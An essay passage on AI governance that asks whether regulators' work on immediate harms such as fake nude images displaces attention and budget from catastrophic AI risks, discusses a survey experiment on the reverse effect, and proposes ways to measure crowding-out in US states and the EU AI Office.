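Even officials who remain alarmed about catastrophic risks may lack time to work on them. A regulator with a fixed budget must choose between investigating fake nude images, which produce thousands of complaints, and studying loss of control, which produces almost none. Victims of the images can press for action by phoning their representatives, and newspapers can print their stories, but the people a future catastrophe would kill do not yet know they are at risk.

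The best-known experiments on competition between AI risks tested the reverse effect: whether talk of human extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as biased software, as some researchers had complained. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

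Hoes and Gilardi's findings suggest that people can worry about two AI dangers at once, which is mildly reassuring. But they tested whether attention to catastrophic risks reduces concern about everyday harms, and the concern here is the reverse. The effect may differ in that direction because people started out much more worried about immediate harms. Reading a headline also takes only a few seconds and uses none of an institution's budget, whereas a minister who hires ten people to deal with deepfakes cannot spend the same money on virologists.

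No published study seems to have measured whether work on present-day AI harms reduces the money, staff or legislative time that governments give to catastrophic ones. The available examples are mixed. The EU delayed its rules on everyday high-risk uses but not those on systemic risk, and Britain and the United States dropped bias from their AI institutes' work. But Britain's institute also took on some ordinary crimes, and the EU's AI Office must handle some everyday complaints. American attorneys general have pursued both kinds of harm in the same lawsuits, so the two do not always compete.

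American states would be a good place to measure the effect, because there are 50 of them and scandals reach them at different times. Researchers could record when a deepfake or chatbot scandal became major news in a state, then measure how many hours of legislative hearings, how many staff and how much money the state devoted to catastrophic AI risks in the year before and the year after. They could compare the change with the change in similar states that had no scandal.

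Researchers testing whether present-day harms crowd out work on catastrophic risks would need to look at total hours as well as shares. Suppose a legislature spends 20 hours a year on AI, four of them on catastrophic risks. After a scandal, it spends 40 hours a year, five of them on catastrophic risks. The share has fallen from 20 to 12.5 per cent, but legislators are spending an hour more on catastrophic risks. If that time had instead fallen from four hours to two while similar states stayed at four, that would be much better evidence that the scandal had displaced other work.

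National news reaches every state, which would blur the comparison between them, and many legislatures may spend no time on catastrophic risks. Records from a single agency would therefore also help. For example, the EU's new ban on nudification apps will probably bring the AI Office more complaints. The Office could record how many hours its safety specialists spend on these complaints, and whether it takes longer than before to answer a developer's report about a dangerous model. It would have to start now, before the complaints build up.
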